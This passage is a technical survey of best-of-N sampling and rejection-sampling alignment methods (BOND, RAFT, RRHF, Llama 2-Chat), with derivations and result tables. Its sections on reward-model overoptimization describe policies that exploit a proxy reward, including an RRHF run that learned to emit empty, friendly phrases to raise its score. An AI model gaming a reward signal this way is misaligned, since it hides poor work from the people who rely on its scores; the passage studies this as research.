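In the earlier example with four answers ranked D, C, B, A, the values of $F$ are 1, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.5. C's chance of winning among ten candidates is $0.95^{10}-0.8^{10}$, or about 49%.

A long response usually has a tiny probability, which makes $F$ and $F^-$ almost equal. Their difference is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, and the formula becomes

$$\pi_N(y) \approx \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, N F(y)^{N-1}$$

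Best-of-N selection can make a response at most N times as probable as it was before selection. With N = 16, it multiplies the probability of a response of median quality by $16\times 0.5^{15}$, or about 0.0005.

The KL divergence from the reference policy follows in one line. Under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the value $u=F(y)$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the winner it has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_N\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log(Nu^{N-1})\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

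because the average of $\log u$ for the winner is $-1/N$. This is exact if rewards vary continuously, so that two draws never coincide. Language models produce discrete text and can repeat themselves, but for years papers used the formula as an equality anyway.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula for best-of-N's KL divergence is in general only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when $N^2$ times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1, which makes repeated candidates improbable. It can be badly wrong when a few responses dominate. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2\approx 0.69$ nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. In the four-answer example with N = 100, the true value is 2.95 nats and the formula gives 3.62. On real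 prompts with one obvious answer, such as a question about the capital of France, the formula was already loose at around 20 candidates. Earlier charts of reward against KL had therefore sometimes made best-of-N look worse than it is, and never better.

The same paper bounds how often the best-of-N sample beats a single fresh draw from the reference policy. Among N + 1 draws from that policy, one picked at random is the best with probability $1/(N+1)$, so the best of the other N beats it at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time.

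The table compares best-of-N with a threshold rule, which keeps sampling until a response scores above a fixed level. If a share $w$ of responses passes, the threshold rule has a KL divergence of $\log(1/w)$ and a win rate of $1-w/2$, and takes $1/w$ draws on average. The table assumes continuous rewards and sets $w$ so that both rules have the same win rate.

| N | KL of best-of-N (nats) | Win rate | KL of threshold rule (nats) | Average draws, threshold rule |
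|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 2.14 | 8.5 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% | 3.48 | 32.5 |

The threshold rule needs about half the samples but moves the policy further from the original model. Beirami and colleagues also conclude that the rule is better for raising reward on a fixed budget but worse for keeping the policy close to the original.

These win rates are based on the reward model's scores. In WebGPT, best-of-64 would have won up to 98% of comparisons by its own reward model's scores, but people preferred it only 68% of the time. The human preference rate is lower partly because the reward model makes mistakes and partly because human comparisons are noisy.

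### Best-of-N as a form of RLHF

The factor $F^{N-1}$ equals $e^{(N-1)\log F}$, which has the same form as the exact solution of the RLHF objective. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that best-of-N is what KL-penalized reinforcement learning would produce with a reward of $\log F(y)$ and a penalty strength of $\beta = 1/(N-1)$. For discrete responses, the reward needs a small correction. A larger N corresponds to a weaker penalty.

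Because this reward is logarithmic, moving a response from the 1st percentile to the 2nd is worth as much as moving it from the 50th to the 100th, so best-of-N mainly avoids bad responses. Its choice also doesn't depend on how far the top response scores above the rest. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both properties make it harder to exploit a reward model's errors.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, best-of-N approaches the optimum of KL-constrained reinforcement learning on the original reward as responses get longer. The result requires N to grow exponentially with response length, so it is limited evidence that the two are close with 16 or 64 samples of a long answer.

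### Too much of a good score

Stiennon and colleagues had already found that when they used PPO to optimize hard against an early reward model, its scores eventually became anti-correlated with what people preferred. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human labelers. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-N and by PPO, and tracked the gold model's score.

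The gold score first rose and then fell as optimization continued. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between methods and depend on the proxy. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty strength.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates and tested it with up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well.

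The best-of-N curve peaks at a distance of $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL is four times as large. Because the KL grows only with $\log N$, if quality peaked at 64 candidates, the gain would not disappear until roughly 890,000. PPO's KL is not limited in this way, since each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Without a penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

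For the gold score to fall, the proxy must become less reliable as responses move away from its training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random noise alone can't explain the decline. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly, but it would still rise.

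PPO used far more KL than best-of-N for the same change in gold score. But Gao and colleagues argue against ranking methods this way, because a policy can change in ways that raise the KL without affecting the reward. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO started behind and then peaked at a higher gold score. These results weaken the case for generalizing from the WebGPT result, although the gold scores came from a model in the same family as the proxies rather than from human judges.

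With both methods, larger proxies and those trained on more data led to higher gold scores, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Adding an explicit KL penalty to PPO had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score reached at a given KL, though this result may depend on the settings used.

Overoptimization also occurs without an explicit reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4 judges response quality.

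A more recent proof attributes the problem to the scorer. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) constructs a proxy that gives the same top score to a group of responses. Because no algorithm can distinguish between these responses by score, the proof places all the true reward on the ones a given algorithm picks least. The shortfall in true reward can then be arbitrarily large while the proxy's measured error stays small. This is a worst case and may be far from how real reward models fail, but it applies to every alignment algorithm, including PPO and filtered self-training, so switching algorithms can't rule it out.

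### Why fine-tuning on winners falls short

SFT on best-of-N winners minimizes $-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_N}[\log\pi(y)]$, which differs from the forward KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_N\,\|\,\pi)$ only by a constant. With unlimited winners and a perfectly flexible network, the result would be exactly the best-of-N distribution $\pi_N$.

In practice, training only approximates the best-of-N distribution, and the loss determines which errors are penalized most. The forward KL averages over the responses that best-of-N selects, so it heavily penalizes a model that gives one of them very low probability, but only slightly penalizes probability left on responses that are never selected.

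In the four-answer example, best-of-100 almost never returns the worst answer, A, which has probability $0.5^{100}$. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives A a probability of 5% and otherwise matches best-of-100. Its forward KL is only 0.05 nats, but its backward KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_N)$, which averages over the model's own responses, is about 3.3 nats.

In experiments, plain SFT on the winning samples imitates best-of-N only weakly. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) found in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* that it did not balance high reward and low KL well. RAFT (2023) keeps the SFT loss but repeats the whole procedure over several rounds. Three papers from 2024 changed the loss instead.

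### Three losses aimed at best-of-N

Amini and colleagues minimize the backward KL directly. Their objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log \pi_N(y)] + H(\pi)$$

where the entropy $H(\pi)$ measures how spread out the policy is. A simpler lower bound, $(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log F(y)] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, performed about as well, and it is the RLHF objective with the log-percentile reward. To estimate $F$, they sample extra responses from the reference model and count how many score lower.

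They tested the method on GPT-2, which they trained to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. For each method they varied N or the penalty strength and looked for the Pareto front, the settings that no other setting beat on both success and KL. Among the trained models, theirs accounted for half the points on the front, whether they measured success by win rate or by average reward. DPO accounted for 42% on one measure and 10% on the other, and PPO for 4% and 33%. Actual best-of-N sampling still did better than any of the trained models. A drawback of the method is that it optimizes its objective with PPO, which filtering was meant to avoid.

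*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) avoids reinforcement learning by also using the worst candidate. The approximate formula for $\pi_N$ implies a specific gap between the best candidate $y_b$ and the worst $y_w$. The average of $\log F$ is $-1/N$ for the best and $-(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N)$ for the worst, so in a perfect copy of best-of-N the log-ratios $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the two differ on average by

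$$c_N = (N-1)\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac{1}{N-1}\right)$$

For N = 8 this is about 18. The loss combines SFT on the best candidate with a squared penalty for missing the target:

$$-\lambda\log\pi(y_b) + (1-\lambda)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - c_N\right]^2$$

Engineers can sample and score all candidates once, in advance, as in ordinary filtering. The method additionally requires only the reference model's probabilities and a second response per prompt. The paper reports high win rates with little change to attributes of the text that the reward didn't target. In the GPT-2 experiment by Amini and colleagues, however, the method produced only 4% to 7% of the points on the Pareto front. That was a rival team's implementation on a small model, so the disagreement remains open.

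BOND, short for best-of-N distillation, uses both directions of the KL divergence:

$$(1-\lambda)\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_N\,\|\,\pi) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_N)$$

This mixture is called the Jeffreys divergence. Minimizing its first term is equivalent to SFT on the winners, and the gradient of its second term is a policy gradient with the log-percentile reward. Sessa and colleagues tried three values of $\lambda$ with a T5 model on news summarization, using N = 8 and 16 samples per prompt to estimate percentiles. Forward KL alone ($\lambda=0$) gained less reward than the other two settings. An equal mixture gained about as much reward as backward KL alone and came close to the best-of-N distribution in both forward and backward KL. A version of BOND outperformed other RLHF algorithms on Google's Gemma models.

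BOND needs fresh samples from the model in training, as PPO does, plus samples from the reference model to estimate each response's reward percentile under that model. The estimate must be more precise when N is large. For example, best-of-64 is much more likely to select a response in the top 0.1% than one in the top 2%, but sixteen reference samples can't separate the two because both will usually beat all sixteen.

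Sessa and colleagues get around this by repeatedly selecting from a few samples. The best of N draws from a best-of-N policy has the same distribution as the best of $N^2$ draws from the original. They therefore train toward best-of-2, make the improved model the new reference, and repeat. Ten exact rounds would match best-of-1,024 without comparing more than two candidates at a time. Ten more would match the best of about a million, so the compute needed for sampling would no longer keep anyone from optimizing past the point where true quality starts to fall.

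## RAFT and the open toolkits, 2023

SFT on best-of-N winners only weakly reproduces the performance of best-of-N sampling. Reward rAnked FineTuning (RAFT) makes up some of the difference by repeating the process. It fine-tunes a model on the winners, samples again from the improved model, and fine-tunes on the new winners. Dong, Xiong and colleagues proposed RAFT in April 2023 as a simpler alternative to PPO, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published a revised version of the paper later that year.

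### The algorithm

The revised version works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. Sample N candidates for each prompt from the current model. (The paper writes K.)
3. Score the candidates with a reward model and keep the best one for each prompt.
4. Fine-tune the current model on these winners with the SFT loss.
5. Return to step 1, and stop when the reward no longer rises.

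The main experiment used batches of 2,048 prompts and, in each round, trained for two epochs on the highest-reward response to each prompt. With N = 32 responses per prompt, a round generates 65,536 responses and trains on 2,048 of them. Unlike ReST-EM, which restarts each round from the base model, RAFT continues from the weights of the previous round.

Repeating rounds of sampling and fine-tuning can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If SFT reproduced the best-of-32 distribution exactly, two rounds would match best-of-1,024 from the original model with 64 draws per prompt instead of 1,024. In practice, SFT moves the model only part of the way toward that distribution, but the saving seems to remain. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), which used the official RAFT code with best-of-32, reports that sampling from the updated model was far more sample-efficient than always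 sampling from the starting checkpoint.

### Ranking within a prompt

The April version of RAFT used a different acceptance rule. It drew one response per prompt, ranked the whole batch by reward, and kept the top fraction. Dong and colleagues later preferred to rank candidates for the same prompt, because reward models are trained only to compare responses to the same prompt. This training doesn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale, so a response that scores 3 on a cooking question may be worse than one that scores 2 on a legal question.

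RAFT keeps only the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change which candidate it keeps. By contrast, an added constant can slow reward weighting badly. PPO is more sensitive to scale than RAFT, and Dong and colleagues subtracted 4.82 from every score so that PPO's starting policy had a reward of about zero.

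Selecting the best candidate for each prompt yields one training example per prompt, even when that candidate is barely better than the rest or all the candidates are poor. Ranking candidates across the batch would drop the poor ones, and Dong and colleagues consider it more sample-efficient when scores for different prompts are comparable.

Another experiment added random noise to the rewards during training. PPO then learned more slowly and ended with a lower true reward, while RAFT changed little. When the noise included a bias shared by all responses to a prompt, that bias could not affect which response RAFT chose. Independent noise on each response does affect the choice, but less than one might expect. If true rewards for a prompt and the noise are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the best of 32 responses by noisy score is on average 1.46 standard deviations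 above the mean in true reward, compared with 2.07 without noise. However, the experiment put PPO at some disadvantage because both methods ran without the usual recentring of rewards.

### The optional KL term

RAFT's basic loop has no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the April version, Dong and colleagues relied on a small learning rate and early stopping, and suggested a KL penalty as future work. The revised version allows one in the ranking score:

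$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the current model and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The penalty lowers the scores of responses that have become much more probable than they were under the starting model. It affects which candidate is selected but isn't part of the training loss.

Suppose two candidates have rewards of 2.0 and 1.8, and training has raised their log-probabilities by 5 nats and 1 nat, respectively. With $\beta = 0.1$, their adjusted scores are 1.5 and 1.7, so the second ranks higher. In the first round the penalty is zero for every candidate, since $\pi_t = \pi_0$. In later rounds, a larger $\beta$ should keep the model closer to its starting point but result in lower reward.

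The penalty also makes the method partly sensitive to the scale of the rewards. If the reward model's scores were three times as large, the same two candidates would have adjusted scores of 5.5 and 5.3, and the first would again rank higher. Engineers who use the penalty therefore have to choose $\beta$ to suit the reward model, as they do with PPO, and they need the starting model's probability for each candidate.

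### The comparison with PPO

The main experiment used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or more harmless of two replies. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open model LLaMA-7B on the 112,000 preferred replies. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the pairs, then optimized the fine-tuned model against it with PPO and with RAFT, using eight A40 GPUs.

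SFT alone gave a mean reward of 0.772. The table compares the two methods applied after SFT. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token on held-out text, so a lower value means the model assigns the text a higher probability.

| | PPO | RAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 2.077 | 2.294 |
| Perplexity | 4.156 | 4.031 |
| Responses sampled per prompt | 1 | 32 |
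| Weights trained | Small add-on matrices (LoRA) | All |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Training time | 8.7 hours (fastest run) | 5 to 7 hours |

RAFT reached a higher reward than PPO, with lower perplexity and in less time. Seven people and GPT-4 also compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts, and both the people and GPT-4 favoured RAFT. The people saw the pairs in shuffled order without labels.

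The difference in reward is smaller than it looks. The model of preferences behind the reward model's loss predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring of two responses about 55% of the time when the gap is 0.217, and 79% of the time when it is 1.305, the gap between PPO and SFT. Most of the improvement therefore came from optimizing against the reward model, and the choice of algorithm mattered much less.

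PPO could also score higher than it does in the table. Dong and colleagues tried several KL penalty coefficients, and a PPO run with a coefficient of 0.05 reached about 2.16, slightly above the 2.143 for RAFT with N = 8. They concede that PPO may be the better choice when the starting model needs only slight modification.

### Was RAFT better, or PPO worse?

The set-up favoured RAFT in several ways. PPO trained only low-rank adaptation (LoRA) matrices, which save memory by leaving the original weights fixed, while RAFT updated every weight. LoRA may not explain the gap, since RAFT did about as well with it as without it in an earlier experiment on movie reviews. But that experiment used a different task and tested RAFT rather than PPO. A comparison with full-weight PPO on the dialogue data would have shown whether LoRA was responsible.

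Dong and colleagues also tuned the two methods unevenly. They varied N and the sampling temperature for RAFT but kept PPO's generation settings fixed. They did search over PPO's penalty, learning rate and number of passes per batch, but both learning rates they tried for PPO were lower than RAFT's.

The main measure was the score from the reward model that both algorithms had trained against. A higher score could therefore mean better replies or better exploitation of the reward model's mistakes. Human and GPT-4 judgments make the second explanation less likely, but they covered only 100 prompts, and results from one 7-billion-parameter model can't establish a general ranking of the algorithms.

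In the April version, RAFT had shown no consistent advantage over PPO. When Dong and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-2.7B to write less toxic text, its mean toxicity score fell from 0.198 to 0.104 with RAFT and to 0.108 with PPO. With a much smaller model, PPO did slightly better. In the experiment on continuing movie reviews in a positive tone, they claim a better trade-off between reward and perplexity for RAFT. But their table lists a mean reward of 1.03 for PPO and 0.43 for RAFT at the same perplexity, which is hard to reconcile with the claim unless the labels were swapped, as they may have been.

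Dong and colleagues also ran a small version of the overoptimization experiment by Gao and colleagues. They treated the 3-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained against two weaker ones. RAFT reached a higher peak gold reward than PPO against either model, and by a wide margin when the weaker model was a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. In the GPT-2 case, RAFT's gold reward then fell significantly as training continued. The decline typically began when the weaker model's score stopped rising or rose more slowly, so waiting for the training reward to level off can mean stopping too late.

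### Where the time goes

RAFT's measured efficiency depends on what is counted. Training requires a forward pass and a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change. Dong and colleagues argue that RAFT saves computation because it runs the backward pass only on the selected responses. For the movie reviews, they used a measure that counts one unit for generating a response and two for each training pass over it. By this measure, PPO with four training passes over each response uses nine units per response.

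By the same measure, RAFT with 32 candidates and two passes over the best one takes 36 units per prompt, which is a lot, but only 1.1 per response. The measure also understates the time generation takes, because a model has to produce a response one token at a time but can train on all its tokens in parallel. According to the documentation of OpenRLHF, an open toolkit for reinforcement learning, generation is the dominant bottleneck of RLHF. RAFT depends heavily on fast generation because, at this setting, it generates 32 responses for every one it trains on.

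The run times partly reflect the software of 2023. In the April experiments, RAFT generated responses in batches, but batch generation made PPO's estimate of the KL penalty unstable, so Dong and colleagues warned that comparing training times directly could be unfair. The later figures of 5 to 7 hours and 8.7 hours show that RAFT was practical on modest hardware, but they provide little evidence about which algorithm would be faster with well-optimized code.

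### RRHF

The same month, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), at Alibaba and Tsinghua University, proposed *RRHF*, which also avoids PPO but makes some use of the losing responses. It collects several responses to each prompt before training and scores them with a reward model. The responses can come from the model itself, other models or people. RFT, a correctness filter from later in 2023, has the same first author but is a separate method.

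RRHF compares rewards with the probabilities that the model in training assigns to the responses. For response $y_i$, with reward $r_i$ and length $|y_i|$ in tokens, it computes the average log-probability per token:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log\pi(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

The loss adds a ranking term to SFT on the best response:

$$L = \sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\,p_i-p_j)\;-\;\log\pi(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)$$

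The ranking term penalizes every pair in which the worse response is more probable per token than the better one, and it is zero for pairs already in the right order. It can't fall below zero, whereas negative weights on old data can drive the probability of a wrong response down without limit. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) objects that RRHF lacks a theoretical account of what it optimizes, and RRHF's loss indeed doesn't follow from the RLHF objective the way reward-weighted SFT does.

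Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF on Anthropic's dataset, starting from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used six responses per prompt, four from the model and two from the dataset. The reward model gave mostly negative scores.

| Method, starting from Alpaca | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| No further training | −1.18 |
| PPO | −1.03 |
| RRHF, responses from diverse beam search | −1.03 |
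| RRHF, responses from random sampling | −0.96 |
| Best-of-4, no training | −0.97 |

Diverse beam search looks for several probable responses that differ from one another. Human raters compared a model trained with RRHF on such responses to one trained with PPO. They preferred RRHF in 27 cases and PPO in 25, and called 48 ties, which supports the claim that the two methods perform about equally. However, the PPO settings came from an existing recipe for a different 6-billion-parameter model.

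Yuan and colleagues also removed the ranking term, which left SFT on the best response. This is close to a single round of RAFT, except that the pool also included the dataset's replies. In a version that used ordinary beam search, the mean reward dropped from −1.03 to −1.14, erasing about three-quarters of the gain over Alpaca. The drop is probably not due to chance, since three repeated runs of RRHF in a similar setting differed by only 0.04. It suggests that the losing responses carried useful information, which RAFT does not use, though it can run more rounds.

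The RRHF paper describes its method as learning to match best-of-N, because the trained model's average reward came close to the average for the best training responses. The gap was 0.07 after one iteration. Repeating the procedure with new samples from the trained model widened it to 0.19 and then 0.29, with a reward of −0.94 after the third iteration, so the description fits a single pass better than repeated ones.

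More frequent sampling quickly failed. Drawing new responses from the current model every 32 steps raised the reward to 0.34, far above anything in the table, but more than quadrupled perplexity. The model had learned to answer with friendly, empty phrases, thanking the user and saying it was glad to help. Adding a KL penalty restored fluent text and gave a reward of −0.86, better than PPO, but it required a reference model and a coefficient to tune, which Yuan and colleagues had set out to avoid.

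### One network at a time

During training, RRHF needs one or two networks and RAFT needs only one. Sampling, scoring and training are separate jobs in RAFT, so it never has to hold the policy and the reward model in memory together, whereas PPO usually holds both at once.

GPU memory affected which reward model Dong and colleagues could use. Their 13-billion-parameter model predicted human choices correctly on 82% of about 6,000 held-out pairs, compared with 76% for a smaller one. At two bytes per parameter, the larger model would take 26 gigabytes and the 7-billion-parameter policy another 14. That leaves little of an A40's 48 gigabytes for the rest of training, and PPO ran out of memory. RAFT could have used the larger model, but they used the smaller one for both methods to keep the comparison equal.

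Separating the steps also makes the method easy to build from existing software. Step 2 is ordinary text generation, step 3 runs a scorer over a file, and step 4 is SFT, which any fine-tuning toolkit supports. Engineers can save the candidates and try another acceptance rule without generating them again. Dong and colleagues argue that the separation also lets engineers check the filtered data for signs of reward hacking.

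*LMFlow* (2023) describes an open toolkit for people with limited computing resources. Dong and colleagues built RAFT on it, and a single command ran the whole procedure, by default on the small GPT-2 model with movie reviews. Their PPO baseline used Hugging Face's TRL library. *OpenRLHF* (2024) describes a later toolkit with its own version of RAFT, which selects the response with the highest reward and fine-tunes the current model on it.

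### Support in 2026

All three toolkits can still run the method, though it is more prominent in some than in others. LMFlow's documentation includes a RAFT tutorial under *Examples*, with the reward-modelling steps that precede it. OpenRLHF has a rejection-sampling script alongside those for SFT and DPO, but its most prominent algorithms are the reinforcement-learning methods PPO, GRPO, REINFORCE++ and RLOO. In September 2026, OpenRLHF added FlashREINFORCE, another reinforcement-learning method, which trains agents without a critic and samples only one response per prompt.

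TRL has moved further towards reinforcement learning. Hugging Face's *Best of N sampling* marks TRL's tool for best-of-N sampling as deprecated, with removal due in version 0.25.0. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), which announced a stable release in March, reports more than 75 post-training methods. The commands listed in Hugging Face's *Examples* include SFT, DPO and GRPO. RAFT appears in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which quotes a paper's claim that RLOO-style reinforcement-learning methods outperform it.

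RAFT has lost some of its original advantage over PPO, since GRPO and RLOO also do without a critic and toolkits such as OpenRLHF have made generation faster. But it is easy to use with TRL even without its own command. Users can generate and score responses, save the highest-scoring ones to a file, and pass that file to the SFT trainer.

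## Llama 2-Chat, July 2023

Three months after the first RAFT paper, Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a family of dialogue models trained largely by rejection sampling. Companies could use the models commercially unless their products had 700 million or more monthly users. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) described the training in far more detail than Meta's competitors had given for their own chat models. Like RAFT, Meta's method fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt, but Meta also collected new human comparisons throughout the project and retrained the reward models on them.

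### Five versions

The team began with SFT on 27,540 examples written by annotators. When the team compared 180 human-written examples with the fine-tuned model's own responses, the model often did about as well as the annotators. The team therefore shifted annotation effort from writing responses to comparing them. An annotator wrote a prompt, saw responses from two variants of the model, chose the better one, and recorded how much better it was. The team collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356.

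As comparisons accumulated, Touvron and colleagues trained better reward models and used them to produce five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. For each version, they sampled N candidates per prompt from the most recent model, scored them, and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt. Annotators then compared responses from the new model, and the researchers used these comparisons to train the next reward models. They considered it essential to collect new comparisons before each new version, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when responses stop resembling its training data.

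| Version | Source of the training responses | PPO afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | The SFT model | No |
| V2 | V1 | No |
| V3 | V2 | No |
| V4 | V3, plus top responses from earlier rounds | No |
| V5 | V4, plus top responses from earlier rounds | Yes |

Unlike in RAFT, each new version started again from the base model.

### Helpfulness and safety scores

Helpfulness and safety can conflict, which makes it hard for one reward model to judge both, so Touvron and colleagues trained a separate model for each. In their examples, a detailed answer on how people set up Ponzi schemes scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety, while a refusal to help someone sell cars that don't run scored 0.20 and 0.95. Both reward models started from chat-model checkpoints, because a reward model with less knowledge than the chat model may give high scores to invented facts.

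They also used the annotators' ratings of how much better the preferred response was. They added a margin $m$ to the usual loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{preferred}})-r(x,y_{\text{other}})-m\big)$$

A stronger preference gets a larger margin, which pushes the two scores further apart. In a test on helpfulness, the margin raised average accuracy from 62.5% to about 63%.

The final helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of Meta's helpfulness test pairs. It agreed with them on 80.7% of pairs when they had rated one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. Rejection sampling with this model should therefore be fairly good at avoiding poor candidates but little better than chance at ordering the best ones. As Llama 2-Chat improved, annotators saw more pairs of nearly equal quality.

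For PPO, the team combined the safety score $R_s$ and the helpfulness score $R_h$ as follows:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15\\ R_h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses scored below it. The rule therefore depends heavily on the safety tags. For example, the Ponzi answer would receive 0.21 if its prompt had a safety tag and 0.98 if it didn't.

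Touvron and colleagues describe this formula only for PPO. For rejection sampling, they scored candidates with the best reward model available at the time, but they don't explain how they combined the two scores. For PPO, they also had to rescale the result to keep training stable and balance it against the KL penalty. Rejection sampling doesn't need this step because it only picks the top candidate.

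Meta also used the safety reward model to filter responses generated with a safety instruction. It added an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" to adversarial prompts, sampled responses, and trained the model to give those responses without the instruction. This sometimes made good answers vague, so Meta kept a new response only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original, which was in effect best-of-2 selection.

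### Breadth and depth

Touvron and colleagues treat rejection sampling and PPO as two reinforcement-learning algorithms that differ in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling has more breadth because it explores N responses to a prompt, while PPO generates one. PPO has more depth because each sample comes from a policy that already includes the previous update, whereas rejection sampling draws the whole dataset from the starting policy before fine-tuning begins. Repeating the procedure over several model versions made this difference less pronounced.

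Within a single version, PPO and rejection sampling differed greatly in depth. Each PPO run had 200 to 400 iterations with a batch size of 512, so it drew new samples hundreds of times, for a total of roughly 100,000 to 200,000 responses. Rejection sampling with 30 candidates per prompt would generate that many responses from only 3,400 to 6,800 prompts.

Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the 70-billion-parameter model, so a run took 18 to 37 hours. The software that divided the model among GPUs initially slowed generation by a factor of about 20. To fix this, the team assembled the weights on each machine before generating and freed the memory afterwards, a switch that rejection sampling avoids.

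### More candidates and a higher temperature

To estimate the potential benefit of rejection sampling, Touvron and colleagues drew up to 100 responses to each training prompt and plotted the maximum and median rewards. The maximum rose with the number of responses, while the median stayed flat. They interpret the gap between the two as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best response.

Any set of varied scores would show this pattern. If rewards were normally distributed, the expected best of 10 samples would be 1.54 standard deviations above the median and the expected best of 100 would be 2.51 above, so the first ten samples would provide most of the gain. The gap is also measured by the reward model's score, and SFT on the highest-scoring samples usually captures only part of it.

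The team then repeated the measurement at different temperatures with an SFT model and an RLHF model, and the best temperature differed between the two. With 10 to 100 samples, the RLHF model's maximum reward was highest at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3, above the 0.7 to 1.0 that Lambert suggests. Temperatures above 1 flatten the model's probabilities. For example, if only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 1.25 changes these to about 0.85 and 0.15.

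A likely explanation is that training on the highest-scoring responses concentrates probability on fewer responses, and a higher temperature restores some of the variety that selection depends on. Touvron and colleagues conclude that engineers with a limited compute budget have to readjust the temperature as training proceeds.

The effect of RLHF on response diversity also depended on the prompt. The researchers sampled 25 responses to each of ten creative and ten factual prompts, at 15 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, and measured how much the responses overlapped. For creative prompts such as "Write a poem", higher temperatures still produced varied responses after RLHF. For factual questions, later versions tended to give the same answer even at high temperatures. This is useful when the answer is correct, but when it is wrong, a filter has few different answers to select from. Adjusting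 one global temperature may not solve this problem.

### Sampling only from the largest model

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, but ran rejection sampling only with the largest. It fine-tuned the smaller models on the largest model's highest-scoring responses. This technique, called distillation, avoided three sets of sampling runs and gave the smaller models examples they might rarely have produced themselves.

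It also meant that the smaller models' fine-tuning data were never on-policy, so this stage was closer to imitating a stronger model than to reinforcement learning. The smaller models trained on-policy only during PPO, which the team ran on all four sizes. Touvron and colleagues left the effect of the distillation for future work, so nobody can tell from their results whether the smaller models would have done better on their own filtered samples.

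### The version that forgot how to rhyme

Up to V3, the team trained each version only on samples from the one before it. Overall performance kept improving, but some abilities got worse. The team found through qualitative analysis that V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems.

Touvron and colleagues suggest further research into the causes of such forgetting. One plausible cause is that each version started from the base model, so V2's skills could reach V3 only through V2's selected responses. Any skill that rarely appeared in those responses, or that the reward model scored low, would have been easy to lose. A small loss in one version would also leave fewer good examples for training the next.

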